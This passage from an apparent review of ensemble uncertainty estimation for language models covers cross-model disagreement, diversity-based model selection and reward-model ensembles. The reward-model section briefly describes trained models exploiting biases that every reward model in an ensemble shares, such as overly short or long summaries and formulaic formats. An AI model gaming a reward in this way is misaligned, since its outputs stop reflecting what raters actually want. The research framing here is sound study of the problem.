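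The self-consistency score is the average difference in meaning between one model's answers to the same question, measured by converting the answers to vectors and comparing them. The combined score is the average difference between that model's answers and those of all five models. Subtracting the self-consistency score from the combined score leaves a cross-model term, which the researchers treat as epistemic uncertainty. For a fair comparison, they used ten answers from one model for self-consistency and two from each of five models for the combined score. A larger language model judged which answers were correct.

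Pooled over all models and tasks, the AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.746 with the combined score and 0.707 with self-consistency. The average gain was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, at 0.15. The gains of 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on translation are less certain because the test used 100 questions per task, and the models made only three to nine errors each on these two tasks.

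Asking one model more often did not replace asking other models. The next table gives the AUROC on trivia questions:

| Model whose answers are scored | 5 of its own answers | 20 of its own answers | 1 answer from each of 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mistral | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Granite | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

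Hamidieh and colleagues also varied the number of models from two to five, with Mistral as the model under test. Each added model raised the AUROC on almost all tasks, with the third usually raising it most. The AUROC also varied less between runs as models were added. The number of answers per model was fixed, so adding models also added answers, but the trivia results suggest that extra answers alone would have helped much less. In another test, they replaced the other developers' models with noisy copies of the model under test. The copies sometimes improved on self-consistency, but by less than the mixed group did.

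The cross-model term can also make a score worse. For Llama, adding it lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626 on school mathematics and from 0.808 to 0.713 on one set of factual questions. The term worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. When they got different questions right, one model's correct answer was often compared with wrong answers from the others. Disagreement is also misleading when many answers are acceptable, as with summaries.

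More disagreement does not necessarily make a better uncertainty score. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared teams of five agents that used one Qwen model with different instructions to teams that also included a smaller Llama model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the mixed teams disagreed on fewer questions (49% instead of 54%), but their vote counts had a higher AUROC (0.881 instead of 0.798). On a set of yes-or-no questions, disagreement fell from 53% to 46% and the AUROC rose from 0.647 to 0.675. When all five agents gave the same answer, the vote count could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

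Developers train on much of the same public text, so models from different developers don't count as members trained on disjoint partitions. Hamidieh and colleagues say their five models probably had overlapping pretraining data, and they warn that shared data or architecture can make cross-model disagreement understate epistemic uncertainty. Some developers also train models on the output of other models, which can pass on errors even when the original texts differ.

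Each developer also chooses its own architecture, amount of data and fine-tuning, so the disagreement between the five models cannot be attributed to data variance alone. Because the models are not random draws from one training procedure, the formulas that separate data variance from training-run variance do not apply to them. Part of their disagreement may come from one model being weaker or phrasing its answers differently.

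If thousands of documents repeat a false claim, a random split puts some of them in every partition, so even truly disjoint partitions would not expose the error.

### Choosing members for diversity

If unrelated models make the same mistakes, a team could try to select the ones that differ most. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, using 38 models from 20 providers. They measured diversity by compressing the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, because two similar responses take up less space when compressed together than separately. They removed the part of this effect that response length and character frequency would explain. The measure requires neither correct answers nor questions from the final test.

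They then ranked all 501,942 possible ensembles of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with ensembles whose members were about equally accurate. An ensemble gave an answer only if at least three, four or five members agreed on it. The table gives averages per 100 questions over ten benchmarks, with the diverse ensembles first in each pair:

| Members that must agree | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Difference in wrong answers | Difference at equal coverage |
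|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 83.9 / 84.3 | 11.4 / 12.7 | −1.26 | −0.99 (−1.55 to −0.42) |
| 4 of 5 | 55.7 / 57.5 | 5.0 / 5.7 | −0.77 | −0.11 (−0.40 to +0.17) |
| 5 of 5 | 29.4 / 30.0 | 1.4 / 1.9 | −0.44 | −0.12 (−0.42 to +0.17) |

The last column compares the ensembles when both answer the same number of questions, with 95% intervals in brackets. This matters because an ensemble can reduce its wrong answers simply by answering less. Under a majority vote, the diverse ensembles still gave about one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions. When four members had to agree, the gain practically disappeared. (The equal-coverage comparison was possible on seven, ten and three benchmarks respectively.)

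The four-member rule is the more relevant test for uncertainty estimates, because it withholds an answer when members disagree too much. The diverse ensembles withheld more answers, but the answers they gave were right as often as those of the other ensembles. Selecting for diversity therefore improved the majority's answers but did not clearly make disagreement a better guide to which answers to trust.

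The gain from diversity was also small compared with differences in accuracy between models. Tieman and Markou used half the questions to identify the best single member of the diverse ensembles, which was right on 84.7% of the other half. The majority vote was right on 72.4%, partly because it left some questions unanswered. Choosing the most common answer, which leaves only ties unanswered, was right on 78.1%.

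Other studies of model selection found similar limits. Turkmen and colleagues chose models one at a time by how much information each added about the correct answer. On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A method that penalised similar answers more heavily added a model with 66.8% accuracy as its third member, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The most accurate model alone had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs, so even the best selection gained little over it.

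Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error on Fermi questions by 6.6% compared with teams made from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team made only from the most accurate model. The error of a five-model mixture depended almost entirely on its members' individual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98, and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were.

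### Reward models with a shared base

Researchers can use reward models to study what ensemble members inherit from shared pretraining. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two answers human raters would prefer. Developers use its scores to train another model or to select the best of several answers. Both processes tend to favour answers that the reward model overrates. An ensemble helps if the other members give those answers lower scores.

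In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The layout resembles a 5 × 5 configuration with pretraining runs in place of data partitions, and all the reward models for a task used the same fine-tuning data. The pretraining seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

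The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when selecting from new answers. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more and tended to overrate the same answers.

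Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds gave better results than ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than a single reward model. This is consistent with the result for late branching, where models that shared more of their training disagreed less without being more accurate. But some errors remained even with separate pretraining. Models trained with these ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement between members did not reveal them.

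*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a model trained on the average of K reward models approaches its limiting performance at a rate of 1/√K. If the reward models share a bias, that limit is the performance of a model trained on the biased reward.

Shared error does more harm when the ensemble chooses among many answers. Afrin and Shihab show that if the ensemble's average error has variance v, the ensemble overrates the answer it rates highest out of n by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset. For five graders whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, this limit is 1.94 with 16 answers. Unlimited graders would lower it only to 1.82, and with 256 answers it would rise to 2.58 even with unlimited graders.

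They also found that when a stronger model's score is used as the true quality, that model's own independent errors look exactly like an error shared by all the graders, while the graders' disagreement stays the same. Comparing the graders with two independent references can remove this effect. An exact checker and a separate model are a better pair than two closely related models, whose errors may be correlated.

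Sharing the entire base saves memory but leaves even less room for members to differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten reward heads on one frozen model with 2 billion parameters. The ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten separate models. It has 20,480 trainable parameters, or 2,048 per head, which suggests that each head is just a weighted sum of the base model's features. If so, the ten heads can weigh these features differently, but none can use information that the base leaves out.

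Disagreement may fail to rise in a new situation when all members share a representation. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a block would move when a robot pushed it. All three used the same frozen image encoder. In familiar conditions, their disagreement one step ahead had a correlation of 0.56 with the physical error. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal value, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal value. A change in lighting, which did not affect the motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

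The encoder's features contained information about the slippery floor. But the three networks received the robot's own speed directly and had learned to ignore how the block responded to a push, which would have shown the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more diverse ensemble to fix the problem. They recommend using networks that take the block's response into account and checking predictions against what the robot observes after each step. In the slippery-floor test, the difference between the predicted and observed image features roughly doubled while disagreement fell.
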